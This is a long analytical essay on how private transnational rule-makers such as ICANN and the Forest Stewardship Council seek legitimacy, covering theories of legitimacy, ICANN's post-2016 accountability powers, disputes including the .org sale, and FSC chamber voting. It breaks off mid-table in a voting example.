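# How private transnational bodies such as ICANN seek legitimacy, and what holders of AI control can learn from them

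## What is legitimacy, and why must a private rule-maker seek it?

Private transnational bodies are organisations, other than states and treaty organisations, that make or apply rules across borders. Some coordinate the internet's technical systems, some certify timber or fish, and others judge disputes in sport. They have become far more common. *Creating Legitimacy for Private Rules* (Schleifer, 2015) cites a count showing almost nine times as many voluntary sustainability standards as in 1990.

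A ministry that gives an order can point to an election or a statute, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) can point to a treaty. A private body usually has none of these. It tells strangers what to do, and a logger in Brazil or a sprinter in Kenya may fairly ask who gave it the authority. Several bodies have had to answer that question in public:

- ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of domain names.
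- The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for managing forests and lets wood from certified forests carry its label.
- Meta's Oversight Board is a panel that Meta created to review the company's decisions about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram.
- The Court of Arbitration for Sport, in Lausanne, gives final rulings on disputes between athletes and sports organisations.
- The World Anti-Doping Agency writes the code on banned substances for international sport, and is a hybrid, since governments share in running it.
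- The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism is a consortium through which technology companies share tools for finding terrorist material.
- The ISEAL Alliance writes meta-standards, which tell bodies such as the FSC how to set and check their own standards.

Companies that control advanced AI increasingly face the same question. Their choices about what a system will and will not do affect people in most countries, and no electorate approved those choices.

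### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy" that people often confuse in argument. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to use penalties or benefits to get people to follow them. It has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it has this right. People who disagree about whether the WTO is legitimate are normally disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, which an opinion poll could not settle.

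A rule-maker can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Imagine a timber label that shoppers trust because they like the logo, even though its inspectors never visit a forest and its board takes money to overlook illegal felling. It has sociological legitimacy but no normative legitimacy. Now suppose another label has honest inspectors, fair rules, and a board on which loggers and villagers both have a say. The loggers refuse to deal with it because of a rumour that foreign competitors control it. This label may well have the right to make its rules, but it has little sociological legitimacy because hardly anyone who matters believes it has that right.

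For Buchanan and Keohane, a right to rule gives people a reason to comply that does not depend on what they think of each rule. Someone who has joined a club and agreed to its rules has a reason to follow the rule about guests even if they find it silly. This is a weaker notion than the one philosophers usually apply to states, which includes a duty to obey every rule and a licence to use force. It is also a lower standard than justice, because people disagree too much about what justice requires for it to serve as a shared test. Progress towards justice also needs working institutions, so withholding support until an institution is fully just would hinder that progress.

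### Why a body without police needs legitimacy

In *Procedural Legitimacy and Private Transnational Governance*, Beisheim and Dingwerth (2008) describe three reasons people follow a rule: fear of coercion, self-interest, and a belief that the rule or its maker is rightful. Private bodies have no police, and their standards generally lack the force of law. They can offer incentives, such as a label that opens a market, but Buchanan and Keohane observe that self-interest is unreliable because what is in a firm's interest can change with circumstances. Private bodies therefore need people to believe that they or their rules are rightful. In *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, Bernstein (2011) adds that authority means people let the body's decision replace their own judgment of the case. A body has no real authority over firms that reconsider their support every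 time it makes a decision.

A voluntary scheme may still need legitimacy, even though anyone who dislikes it can formally leave. Beisheim and Dingwerth argue that being binding is a matter of degree and that a rule can bind socially without binding in law. Exit, meaning the ability to leave without excessive hardship, is also not always available. A forestry company often has it because more than fifty forest certification schemes exist side by side, according to *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012), but a professional athlete who rejects the Court of Arbitration for Sport has no other Olympic movement to join.

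How much each kind of legitimacy matters depends on how easily people can leave. If they can leave easily, a body must keep them believing in it or lose them. When leaving would do them serious harm, the body can survive even if many of them stop believing in it. Whether its power is morally justified then becomes a more pressing question, because the people under its rules never had much choice.

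Beisheim and Dingwerth think that legitimate procedures help a private body get its way for three reasons. People who took part in making a rule feel it is theirs, open discussion changes some minds, and published information lets outsiders shame those who break the rule. They tried the idea on the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets guidelines for how companies report on their environmental and social record. Broad participation and discussion seemed to matter most while the scheme was gaining legitimacy, and transparency and accountability seemed to matter most for keeping it. They chose this single case to see whether the idea was plausible, so it is weak evidence for a general law.

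### Who takes part, how they decide, what they achieve

Scholars of the European Union have done much to distinguish the sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, identified two in 1970. Input legitimacy comes from letting the governed participate and responding to what they want. Output legitimacy comes from solving the problems that the rules exist to solve. In Abraham Lincoln's terms, input is government by the people and output is government for the people.

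*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) argues that judging legitimacy by people's demands and the results they get leaves out everything that happens in between. Schmidt calls this missing part throughput, or governing with the people. It covers how effectively decision-makers work, whether they answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see the process, and whether affected groups can be heard.

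Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that good results can often make up for low participation, and participation for poor results. Good throughput, meaning good procedure, can make up for neither, they argue, but bad procedure casts doubt on both. If a standards body quietly favoured one large member, people would doubt both its consultations and its results, even if both were sound. Schmidt is describing how the public tends to react, and she developed the claim for the EU, which has elections and treaties behind it. A private body has less to fall back on, so the damage should, if anything, be worse.

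Mena and Palazzo applied these ideas to private schemes in which companies and civil society organisations make rules together. They judge input by inclusion, fair procedure, the search for consensus, and transparency, though Schmidt would class fair procedure and transparency as throughput. They judge output by how much of an industry the rules cover, whether the rules address the problem, and whether anyone enforces them. Coverage is a difficult test for voluntary rules, since even a fair and strict scheme can achieve little if the worst firms never join.

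Private rule-makers face a problem with input that states mostly avoid, which is identifying the people their rules affect. Everyone roughly knows who a state's citizens are, but nobody has a list of the people affected by a forest standard. Schleifer notes that many scholars therefore give up on models built around elections and look to deliberative democracy, which asks that everyone affected by a rule have an equal chance to speak as it is being made. That standard is demanding, and somebody still has to decide who counts as affected.

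Scharpf's and Schmidt's categories concern what a body does. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman described three types of legitimacy based on why an audience approves of an organisation. Legitimacy is pragmatic when the audience supports the organisation out of self-interest, and moral when the audience judges that supporting it is right. It is cognitive when the organisation is so understandable and familiar that the audience takes it for granted. All three are forms of sociological legitimacy, and none shows that the body has a right to rule.

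### A moral test for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test of the right to rule that people with different moral views could agree on. They had in mind institutions that states create, such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council, so their test needs some adjustment for private bodies.

They first reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many states oppress their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak democracy cannot really refuse to join the WTO, many layers of delegation separate voters from global officials, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy is not feasible, because there is no worldwide public and no political structure through which it could act.

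They propose three substantive criteria instead. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. Comparative benefit means that it provides goods people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better without an excessive burden in switching to it. Institutional integrity means that it does not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

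Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failed integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to buy food and other humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Buchanan and Keohane considered the gravest charge to be that the UN's overseers had not followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

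An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the criteria and meets them more fully. In a grim enough situation, an institution might fail one and still deserve support.

However, outsiders can rarely tell whether an institution meets these conditions, because insiders know more and have reasons to withhold it. People also disagree about what these institutions should do. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add conditions about information and argument. An institution must give reliable, usable information to those who hold it to account, and must publicly justify its more controversial policies. It must also let outsiders challenge the terms of its accountability, including who gets to judge it.

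This last requirement is important. On their analysis, accountability needs standards, information about performance, and someone able to penalize failure. The World Bank has long had all three, but its largest donor countries were the ones able to impose penalties, so more accountability of that kind would only have entrenched the problem. A private body that answers scrupulously to its corporate funders has much the same problem.

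Buchanan and Keohane think that when an institution persistently withholds information, people may reasonably assume the worst, as a buyer may when a seller won't let a mechanic inspect a used car. Campaigners, journalists and researchers outside the institution do most of the checking. Each has only some of the information, and officials who can't predict when someone will put it together have a reason to behave.

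Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it, and they rely on legislatures to impose penalties that civil society cannot. The consent requirement fits private bodies poorly, since nobody asked parliaments to ratify the FSC. The nearest equivalent is toleration by governments that could regulate the body or forbid its activities but have not. Toleration is weaker than consent, because a legislature may never have examined the body, and it means little unless the government could have stepped in.

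Bernstein objects to the wider habit of starting from democratic theory. He points out that an institution can meet a philosopher's criteria and still fail to satisfy its real audiences, whose demands change over time and differ between fields. He notes that private schemes for social and environmental problems face stricter democratic demands than state-led arrangements do. This is a fair warning to anyone designing an institution, but it does not refute Buchanan and Keohane's moral test, because Bernstein is asking what people currently accept as a justification for power, not what would justify it.

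### From self-interest to shared rule

The best-known account of how a body with no authority from any state might come to be accepted as a rule-maker grew largely out of forestry. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, recount that governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, and that leading environmental groups then turned to certification. A certification scheme sets a standard, inspectors verify that firms comply, and buyers along the supply chain reward those that do.

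Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, call such schemes "non-state market driven" governance. They argue that these schemes seek political legitimacy, by which they mean a community of firms and social groups that accepts "shared rule as appropriate and justified". Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, set out the three phases they expect a successful scheme to pass through.

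In the initiation phase, the firms that join are easy to recruit. Some already meet most of the standard, and others have suffered a boycott or public shaming. Everyone acts from self-interest, and the scheme occupies only a niche.

Problems start in the next phase, building widespread support. The firms still outside would find the standard more expensive to meet, and customers are not offering enough extra money to make joining worthwhile, so these firms stay out until the scheme relaxes its rules. If it refuses, the industry may set up a less strict rival, as happened in forestry. Competition and shared learning may later bring the rival standards closer together. Bernstein and Cashore see three possible outcomes from there: governments regulate, which ends the scheme; the rivalry continues while firms look for a way out; or the scheme reaches the final phase.

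In that final phase, called political legitimacy, business, social and environmental groups all treat the scheme as the proper place to settle their disputes. A firm that at first considered what membership would cost and bring in, which political scientists call a logic of consequences, now considers what a responsible firm in its position ought to do, a logic of appropriateness. In Suchman's terms, its support has changed from pragmatic to moral.

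Bernstein and Cashore present this as a framework with preliminary propositions, in which the last phase is not inevitable. Levin and colleagues list other possible futures, including a strong scheme that never leaves its niche, a weak one that becomes permanent, and a hybrid of public and private authority. They add one of their own, in which a private scheme attaches to a treaty and fills its gaps. Their example is the Gold Standard, which certifies that carbon projects under the Kyoto Protocol also serve local development and the wider environment.

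In the middle phase, a scheme wins over reluctant firms by asking less of them, so it may gain acceptance by giving up part of what justified it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether a weaker rule covering most of an industry does more good than a strict rule covering a small part of it. The account also depends on customers who can reward good conduct. The Court of Arbitration for Sport and Meta's Oversight Board have no such customers, so any acceptance they win must come some other way.

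### What bodies do to earn it

A legitimation strategy is anything a body does to become legitimate or to be seen as legitimate. Five recur.

The most visible strategy for seeking legitimacy is to give stakeholders seats. A multistakeholder structure gives formal roles to several kinds of affected group, as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) does with separate chambers for environmental, social and economic interests. A related strategy is to fund participation, since a seat is of little use to a group that cannot pay for travel or spare the staff. Both strategies aim at input legitimacy, which comes from involving affected groups in making the rules.

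Accountability reform aims to improve throughput legitimacy. The body publishes its reasons, opens a route for complaints, or gives someone the power to overturn its decisions or remove its leaders. Independence from founders is related but separate, and depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the decision-makers, and who can rewrite the rules under which they work. With outside checking, another organisation examines whether the body or its members do what they promised.

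Only outside checking comes close to testing results, and only if the checkers look at the forest as well as the paperwork. Some bodies pursue results more directly by relying on expertise. According to research Schleifer cites, the founders of the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, stressed expert-based effectiveness to make up for a less participatory structure. If Schmidt is right that good procedure cannot replace good results, a body that works only on its procedures leaves a large gap in its legitimacy.

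All of these strategies take money, time or some loss of control, which tempts a body to adopt the label but do less than it implies. Schleifer reports that Luc Fransen and Ans Kolk compared twenty-two multistakeholder schemes and found wide differences in how inclusive they really were. The two warned that organisations could, to some extent, avoid their critics and still use the name "multistakeholder". Formal means of redress are even rarer, and Schleifer notes that only 30 of the 426 voluntary sustainability standards Axel Marx examined had clear procedures for settling disputes.

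## How did ICANN replace US government oversight?

ICANN has tried most of these strategies. Until 2016, the US government also oversaw it. When the government withdrew, ICANN's participants had to design another way to hold the board to the organization's rules.

### What ICANN coordinates

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) describe several lists that the organisation helps to keep. One records the top level of the domain name system, the endings of web addresses such as .org or .ke. Another records the blocks of internet addresses (the numbers machines use to find one another) that each of five regional registries has received. Others record protocol numbers, the codes that let software from different makers read the same data in the same way. The IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, are the clerical work of keeping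 these lists.

The top level of the domain name system is called the root. When someone types example.org, their internet provider's computer queries a root server to find the machines that handle .org. It then queries one of those machines about example.org and gets back the site's numerical address. Every root server works from a copy of the same file, which has fewer than 1,500 entries. If someone deleted the entry for .org, millions of websites and email addresses would stop working once stored copies of the entry expired, even though the machines that host them were unchanged.

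Whoever controls that file therefore has power. In 2022 Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain ending, .ru. ICANN refused because it thought it had to stay neutral, but the request shows that a government at war believed the file could be used against its enemy.

ICANN exercises a less visible power every day through its contracts. A company needs a contract with ICANN to run a general domain ending such as .com, and ICANN writes its policies into those contracts and into the ones it signs with registrars, the firms that sell domain names to the public. ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes therefore binds a shopkeeper in Lagos who registers a .com name, even if the shopkeeper has never heard of ICANN.

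Anyone can leave ICANN's system by setting up a rival root, and several people have. But leaving is useless in practice, because a name in a rival root only works for people whose computers consult it.

According to an essay on CircleID, an internet industry site, ICANN has usually defended itself by presenting its work as technical rather than political and by pointing to the stable internet it helps to run. Critics replied that ICANN makes competition policy and defines trademark rights across the world, and asked why a private non-profit should do that. A stable internet could not settle the argument, because the critics were questioning ICANN's right to make these decisions rather than its results.

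### From 1998 to 2016

Until 1998 Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept most of these lists under US government research contracts. That January he asked the operators of eight root servers to copy the root file from his machine instead of the government contractor's, and they did. US officials objected, and within days Postel reversed the change and called it a test. The root's authority depended on whom the operators chose to copy from, and they had followed Postel without asking the government.

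In June 1998 the US Commerce Department published a plan for a private non-profit to take over. ICANN incorporated in California that September and signed an agreement with the department in November. From 2000 a separate contract covered the IANA functions. Under it, officials checked changes to the root file before they took effect, and the department could give the work to someone else. The department showed that this threat was real in March 2012, when it cancelled its tender because no bid met its requirements. ICANN had to bid again before it won the contract that July.

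ICANN also tried something close to democracy in October 2000, when it let anyone aged sixteen or over vote online for five directors, one from each region of the world. About 158,000 people registered, about 76,000 completed the steps they needed to vote, and 34,035 voted. More than half of the votes came from Asia, 3,449 from North America, and 130 from Africa.

In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that global elections were unworkable, and the board abandoned them. Instead, a nominating committee chose some directors and ICANN's policy bodies chose others. Ordinary users got an advisory committee, which at first had no vote on the board.

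Lynn had a point, since 34,000 self-selected voters could hardly represent several hundred million users, and a well-organised campaign could have captured a region's seat. But the elections had produced directors whom insiders had not picked. One of them, Karl Auerbach, had to sue ICANN to see its corporate records, and a California judge ruled in his favour in July 2002.

The US government reduced its oversight in 2009 with the Affirmation of Commitments, which replaced ICANN's regular reports to the Commerce Department with accountability reviews every three years by teams drawn largely from ICANN's own community. But the department kept the IANA contract, which other governments resented, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the department said it would give up its role if the community could agree on a replacement that did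 not put governments in charge.

Four American states sued to stop the handover, but on 30 September 2016 a federal judge in Texas refused to block it. The contract expired at the end of that day.

### What replaced the contract

Under the contract, the US government had been ICANN's outside enforcer because it could refuse to renew. The planners needed a substitute, and California law offered two. A member would have had broad powers over the corporation, while a designator can appoint and remove directors but has only such other powers as the bylaws grant. BTW Media explains that the planners deliberately chose a designator over a member. ICANN's directors also owe their duties to ICANN, not to whoever nominated them, so no group can instruct a director how to vote.

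The designator is the Empowered Community, a legal association of five bodies that already existed inside ICANN:

- The Address Supporting Organization speaks for the regional registries that hand out internet addresses.
- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization brings together the managers of country endings such as .ke.
- The Generic Names Supporting Organization covers endings such as .com, and includes registries, registrars, other businesses and non-commercial groups.
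- The At-Large Advisory Committee speaks for individual users.
- The Governmental Advisory Committee consists of governments.

According to BTW Media, anyone who objects when the board changes an ordinary bylaw has 21 days to persuade one of the five bodies to adopt the complaint. That body then has seven days to find a second body to support it, or the challenge ends. If a second body agrees, the community holds a public forum without a vote. Each of the five bodies then has 21 days to support the challenge, object or abstain, and silence counts as abstention.

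Different powers need different levels of agreement:

| Power | Needed to reach a forum | Needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | One body and one supporter | Four in support, no more than one against |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | One body and one supporter | Three in support, no more than one against |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | Board proposes it | Three in support, no more than one against |
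| Approve the sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | Board proposes it | Four in support, no more than one against |
| Remove a director whom the nominating committee chose | One body and one supporter | Three in support, no more than one against |
| Remove a director whom one of the five bodies chose | That body alone | Three-quarters of that body |
| Recall the whole board, except the president | One body and two supporters | Four in support, no more than one against |
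| Demand reconsideration or an independent review | One body and one supporter | Three in support, no more than one against |

When governments give ICANN's board formal consensus advice and the board acts on it, they can't vote on a challenge to that action. Using a power in that challenge then takes three supporters instead of the usual four.

Four of the five community bodies must agree to reject a budget, so it survives if two are too busy to take part. Even if the community did reject a budget, ICANN would keep operating under a caretaker budget.

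The community can't propose a bylaw of its own either, but it can veto changes to the fundamental bylaws. According to ICANN (2025), these include the bylaws on the organisation's mission, the way it selects directors and its accountability mechanisms. The board therefore can't dismantle the arrangement by itself. If the board ignores a valid decision, the Empowered Community can take ICANN to court.

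### Which powers the community has used

The community regularly uses its power to approve changes to fundamental bylaws. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) describes its first forum, which considered moving the handling of complaints to a new board committee. BTW Media reports further approvals in 2023 and July 2026. The 2026 changes altered the timing of two reviews of the IANA functions and let members of one oversight committee send alternates. Four bodies supported the changes and the governments abstained. The community also formally appoints directors, though in practice it confirms choices others have made.

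There is no public record of the community rejecting a budget or a bylaw, removing a director for misconduct, or recalling the board. It has come closest to doing any of these in a dispute over the accountability reviews, which the 2016 bylaws adopted from the Affirmation of Commitments and now require every five years.

*ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025) recounts how the quarrel began. The third review finished in 2020. The board postponed the fourth by a year in 2024, then in May 2025 put it off indefinitely while the community considered how reviews should work, which people at ICANN call the "review of reviews". There was a practical case for delay, since the reviews depend on volunteers who mostly have day jobs, and ICANN had still not carried out all of the third review's recommendations. But the board had let the deadline set by the bylaws pass.

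In June 2025 the At-Large committee, which speaks for users, asked the other four bodies to join it in demanding that the board reconsider, but none did. It was the first time since 2016 that any of the five had made such a request.

They did not all think the board was right. In a letter that August, the committee (ALAC, 2025) reported that several representatives had called disregard for the bylaws a problem but doubted that a fourth review would fix it. The country-code body gave a similar explanation in public, according to BTW Media. The committee later complained that the others had dismissed its petition "without explanation", which is hard to reconcile with its own letter.

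In May 2026 the board changed the bylaws to authorise the pause. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) asked the community to reject the change. The committee estimated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. It also accused the board of rewriting an obligation only after breaking it.

The other bodies had a week to respond. Minutes from the GNSO Council (2026), which runs the generic names body, show that several members shared some of the committee's concerns. The internet providers' representative had objected to earlier delays but did not want to undermine a review of reviews already half finished. The registries supported the board's change. All twenty votes were against the petition.

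The country-code council also declined. The regional address registries asked for views on their mailing lists, and the NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) reports that nobody wrote in support. Wheeler then notified the five bodies that the challenge had lapsed (*Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, 2026).

Defenders of the system can fairly say that one group could not present its own view as the view of the whole internet. The other groups heard the complaint and disagreed about the remedy. The board may also behave better because these powers exist, but outsiders cannot tell, since the powers would go unused whether they deterred the board or were too hard to use.

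The episode is still troubling under Buchanan and Keohane's test of whether an institution broadly keeps to its own procedures and lets outsiders judge it. The board suspended the accountability reviews, which are one of the main ways people outside the board learn how ICANN is doing, and the community's attempt to use its strongest power failed before it reached a public forum. The system may work against a board that steals ICANN's money, because all five bodies would object to that. It is much less effective against slow neglect, which is seldom urgent to more than one of them at a time.

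### The sale of .org

The hardest test of the new arrangement was a proposed sale that the community powers did not cover. The non-profit Public Interest Registry runs .org, a domain ending that many charities and campaign groups use and that had about ten million names at the time. In November 2019 the registry's parent, the Internet Society, announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices that June. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, was advising Ethos.

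The Internet Society argued that the money would give it a secure endowment in place of income from a single business. Charities saw a threat, because an organisation that has printed its web address on every leaflet for twenty years can't easily change it and would have to pay whatever the new owner charged. Some also feared that a profit-seeking owner would give in when a government or company wanted a critic's website taken down.

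More than 800 organisations signed a petition against the sale, and in January 2020 protesters gathered outside ICANN's office in Los Angeles. Ethos responded by offering to limit average price rises to 10% a year for eight years and to create a council with a veto over some of the registry's policies. Critics doubted that a council would restrain the owner if the owner helped choose its members.

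The registry's contract with ICANN required ICANN's consent to a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. The Empowered Community could not have overturned the board's consent, because none of its powers covers decisions about contracts. It could only have sought a review afterwards or tried to remove directors.

California's attorney general was better placed, because ICANN is a Californian public-benefit corporation and state law makes the attorney general responsible for supervising such bodies. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April, days before ICANN's deadline for a decision, he wrote to urge it to reject the deal. He criticised the secrecy around Ethos and the debt the deal would place on the registry, and warned that his office would take whatever action it thought necessary. ICANN moved its deadline to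 4 May, and its board withheld consent on 30 April.

The board objected that the sale would replace a non-profit with a company that answered to its investors, and would leave the registry with $360 million of debt. It also said Ethos had no convincing plan for protecting the people who used .org. Protesters had been making most of these points for months.

The timing suggests that Becerra influenced the decision more than the community did. ICANN refused fifteen days after his letter, and unlike the protesters, he could have taken it to court. But the board had been questioning the parties since December, and without the protests a state official might never have looked at a contract between two non-profits. Only the directors know how they would have voted without the letter. Most plausibly, the protesters supplied the arguments and Becerra made them harder to ignore. The accountability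 mechanisms created in 2016 played almost no part.

That outcome pleased the charities, but it depended on luck. Becerra answered to Californians, who are a minority of the people with .org addresses. Another attorney general might have had no interest in the case, or might have pressed ICANN to do something the rest of the world opposed.

### Winning a review without winning the domain

People whom ICANN has harmed can use the Independent Review Process, a form of arbitration, without persuading any of the five bodies. They must show that a breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws directly harmed them. Each side picks one panellist, and those two pick a third. The panel examines the facts afresh and decides whether ICANN broke its rules, but it may not replace the board's reasonable business judgment with its own. ICANN pays for the panel, and each side normally pays its own lawyers.

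The process has become stronger. In 2010 the first panel to rule against ICANN, in a case about the domain ending .xxx, treated its decision as advisory, and ICANN chose to follow it. Under the current bylaws, ICANN agrees to be bound by panel rulings. If the board rejects one, the claimant can ask a court to enforce it.

But the bylaws are much more restrictive about what a panel may order. It can declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that ICANN suspend a decision. A panellist can grant temporary relief while the case is running. The listed powers don't include awarding a domain or damages.

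ICANN removed the price cap on .org domains despite more than 3,200 public comments on the contract. Namecheap, a registrar, challenged the decision before an independent review panel. CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP* (2023) reports that the panel found the decision invalid and in violation of ICANN's bylaws. According to BTW Media, the panel faulted ICANN for acting without enough openness, a formal board decision or a proper process for determining the global public interest. The ruling concerned procedure and did not hold that ICANN had to cap prices. By November 2024, Namecheap and ICANN were in a second review (ICANN, 2024).

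This gap came into dispute in 2026, when ICANN opened its first general round of applications for new domain endings since 2012. That September, Sophia Bekele argued in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* that applicants can win a review and still get nothing. Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, which wanted to run .africa, so she has a stake in the argument. Her evidence is her own case and the dispute over .web.

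In the .africa case, a panel found in 2015 that ICANN's board had broken the organization's bylaws. ICANN resumed DotConnectAfrica's application, then rejected it because too few African governments supported it. A South African registry received .africa in 2017. DotConnectAfrica sued, and Bekele recalls ICANN arguing in court that DotConnectAfrica should have asked for another review. The California courts ruled against DotConnectAfrica because it had told the panel that it had given up its right to sue.

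The .web case began in 2016, when a company called Nu Dot Co won an auction with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, then turned out to have secretly funded the bid. The runner-up, Afilias, won a review in 2021. The panel found that ICANN had wrongly failed to decide whether the secret funding broke the rules, but left that decision to ICANN, whose board later sided with Nu Dot Co. Afilias's successor, Altanovo, started a second review and withdrew it in 2026.

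Verisign may have paid Altanovo to drop the case. Domain Incite, a trade news site, inferred this from Verisign's statement. If that inference is right, Altanovo lost the domain but got compensation from a competitor, not from ICANN's accountability system. Bekele may therefore be wrong to count Altanovo as another winner that got nothing.

According to Bekele, ICANN argued in the second .web case that the panel had no authority to order the steps that would have given Altanovo the domain. The list of powers in the bylaws supports that reading. There is also a reasonable argument for it, since unfair treatment by ICANN doesn't prove that an applicant should have won, and awarding the domain could take it from a rival who had done nothing wrong.

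Even so, ICANN's position leaves a gap in its accountability. A panel can find that the board broke the rules, but the same board then usually decides what to do about it. Letting panels order a new decision by someone other than the board, or compensation for a wasted application, would close much of that gap without letting three arbitrators award domains. This matters to applicants in the 2026 round, who paid $227,000 for each domain ending they sought.

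### AFRINIC and the courts

The regional address registries depend on national courts even more visibly. AFRINIC, which allocates internet addresses in Africa, is incorporated in Mauritius. In 2021 it tried to take back millions of addresses from Cloud Innovation, a company it accused of breaking the terms of the allocation. Cloud Innovation sued, and a Mauritian court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. As more lawsuits followed, AFRINIC could not fill its board seats, and by 2022 it had too few directors to make decisions.

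Cloud Innovation then asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs an organisation under a judge's supervision. The court agreed and required an election, which eventually produced a new board in 2025.

Lu Heng, the businessman behind Cloud Innovation, gives his side of the continuing dispute in CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*. He writes that the Supreme Court of Mauritius ordered AFRINIC in June 2025 to list Cloud Innovation as a member, and that in October 2026 the receiver demanded its removal and copied the demand to the prime minister. This is a litigant's account of his own case, but it leaves little doubt that the parties look to the Mauritian courts and government for a decision.

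Court cases helped to leave AFRINIC, Africa's regional internet registry, without a board, and a court later stepped in to fix this. ICANN, which recognises the regional registries, could protest but could not appoint directors or unfreeze an account. Network operators across Africa had to wait for judges in Mauritius, where AFRINIC was registered as a company.

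## How did the Forest Stewardship Council gain authority through markets and voting?

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had to persuade companies to follow its rules, because a company that dislikes them can sell timber without its label. ICANN did not have this problem, because everyone with a website needs the root. The FSC also had no government contract behind it. Industrialised countries had reason to want the forest convention that failed at Rio in 1992, but Dingwerth (2017) notes in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* that the countries with much of the remaining forest regarded forests as a matter for their own governments.

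Environmental groups, timber firms, retailers, Indigenous organisations and others founded the FSC in Toronto the following year. They had appointed themselves, so they needed to justify their authority. According to Dingwerth, they copied the forms of international institutions, with a general assembly of members as the highest authority and a set of principles that read like a treaty. They also emphasised their democratic decision-making. This was partly strategic, but many of the founders came from grassroots environmental groups and believed in it. Before the FSC had any saved forests to show, it could defend its rules by showing that both loggers and their critics had voted on them.

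FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 171.4 million hectares of certified forest, roughly 4% of the world's total. Only 13.5 million of those hectares are tropical, although alarm about tropical deforestation was a major reason the FSC was founded.

### From the forest to the shop

The FSC's standard rests on ten principles, which cover matters such as obeying the law, respecting workers and Indigenous peoples, and protecting valuable habitats. National groups adapt the details to local forests. Forest companies hire independent auditors, called certification bodies, which are accredited to apply the standard. These auditors carry out the inspections rather than the FSC itself, and another organisation, Assurance Services International (ASI), oversees the certification bodies.

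According to *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015), auditors then inspect the forest, and if it passes, the company receives a five-year certificate. The auditors return every year and issue a corrective action request when they find a breach. A company that doesn't fix the problem quickly can lose its certificate.

Forest certification would mean little to a shopper if certified logs got mixed with others at the sawmill. So the sawmill, the trader and the furniture maker each need a chain-of-custody certificate, which commits them to recording how much certified wood comes in and goes out. There are about 68,000 of these certificates, compared with fewer than 1,700 for forests.

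The Council's rules get their force from buyers at the end of the supply chain. Home Depot, the American hardware chain, promised in 1999 to favour certified wood after campaigners protested at its shops. A retailer of that size can refuse timber from suppliers in any country, which no forestry ministry can do. Blackman and colleagues report that forest managers in northern Mexico sought certificates to sell to Europe.

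Market demand was not the only reason forest managers got certified. In southern Mexico the government offered them incentives to do so because it lacked the staff to enforce its own forestry law. Demand was also not always strong enough to keep people in the FSC, and many Mexican communities and companies have left. At least 100 Mexican forests had earned certificates since 1996, but only 48 still had one by 2015.

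### How the votes count

The FSC has more than 1,200 members in over 90 countries, and each belongs to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. Economic members at first held a quarter of the votes, but the FSC raised their share to a third within a few years. Each chamber now holds a third of the votes, according to the FSC's American branch. Within each chamber, members from the North (broadly, richer countries) and members from the South each hold half the votes, however many members each group has. This equal weight does not ensure that Southern members can afford to take part as fully as Northern ones.

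The rules of procedure that the FSC (2025) used for its latest assembly set three conditions for passing a motion:

- Members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber must cast a vote.
- More than half of the vote in each chamber must be in favour.
- At least two-thirds of the vote across all the chambers must be in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first condition but not the other two.

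Suppose 1,000 members vote on a motion, and in the economic and environmental chambers the North and South vote alike:

| Group | Members voting | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic chamber | 500 | 450 | 90% |
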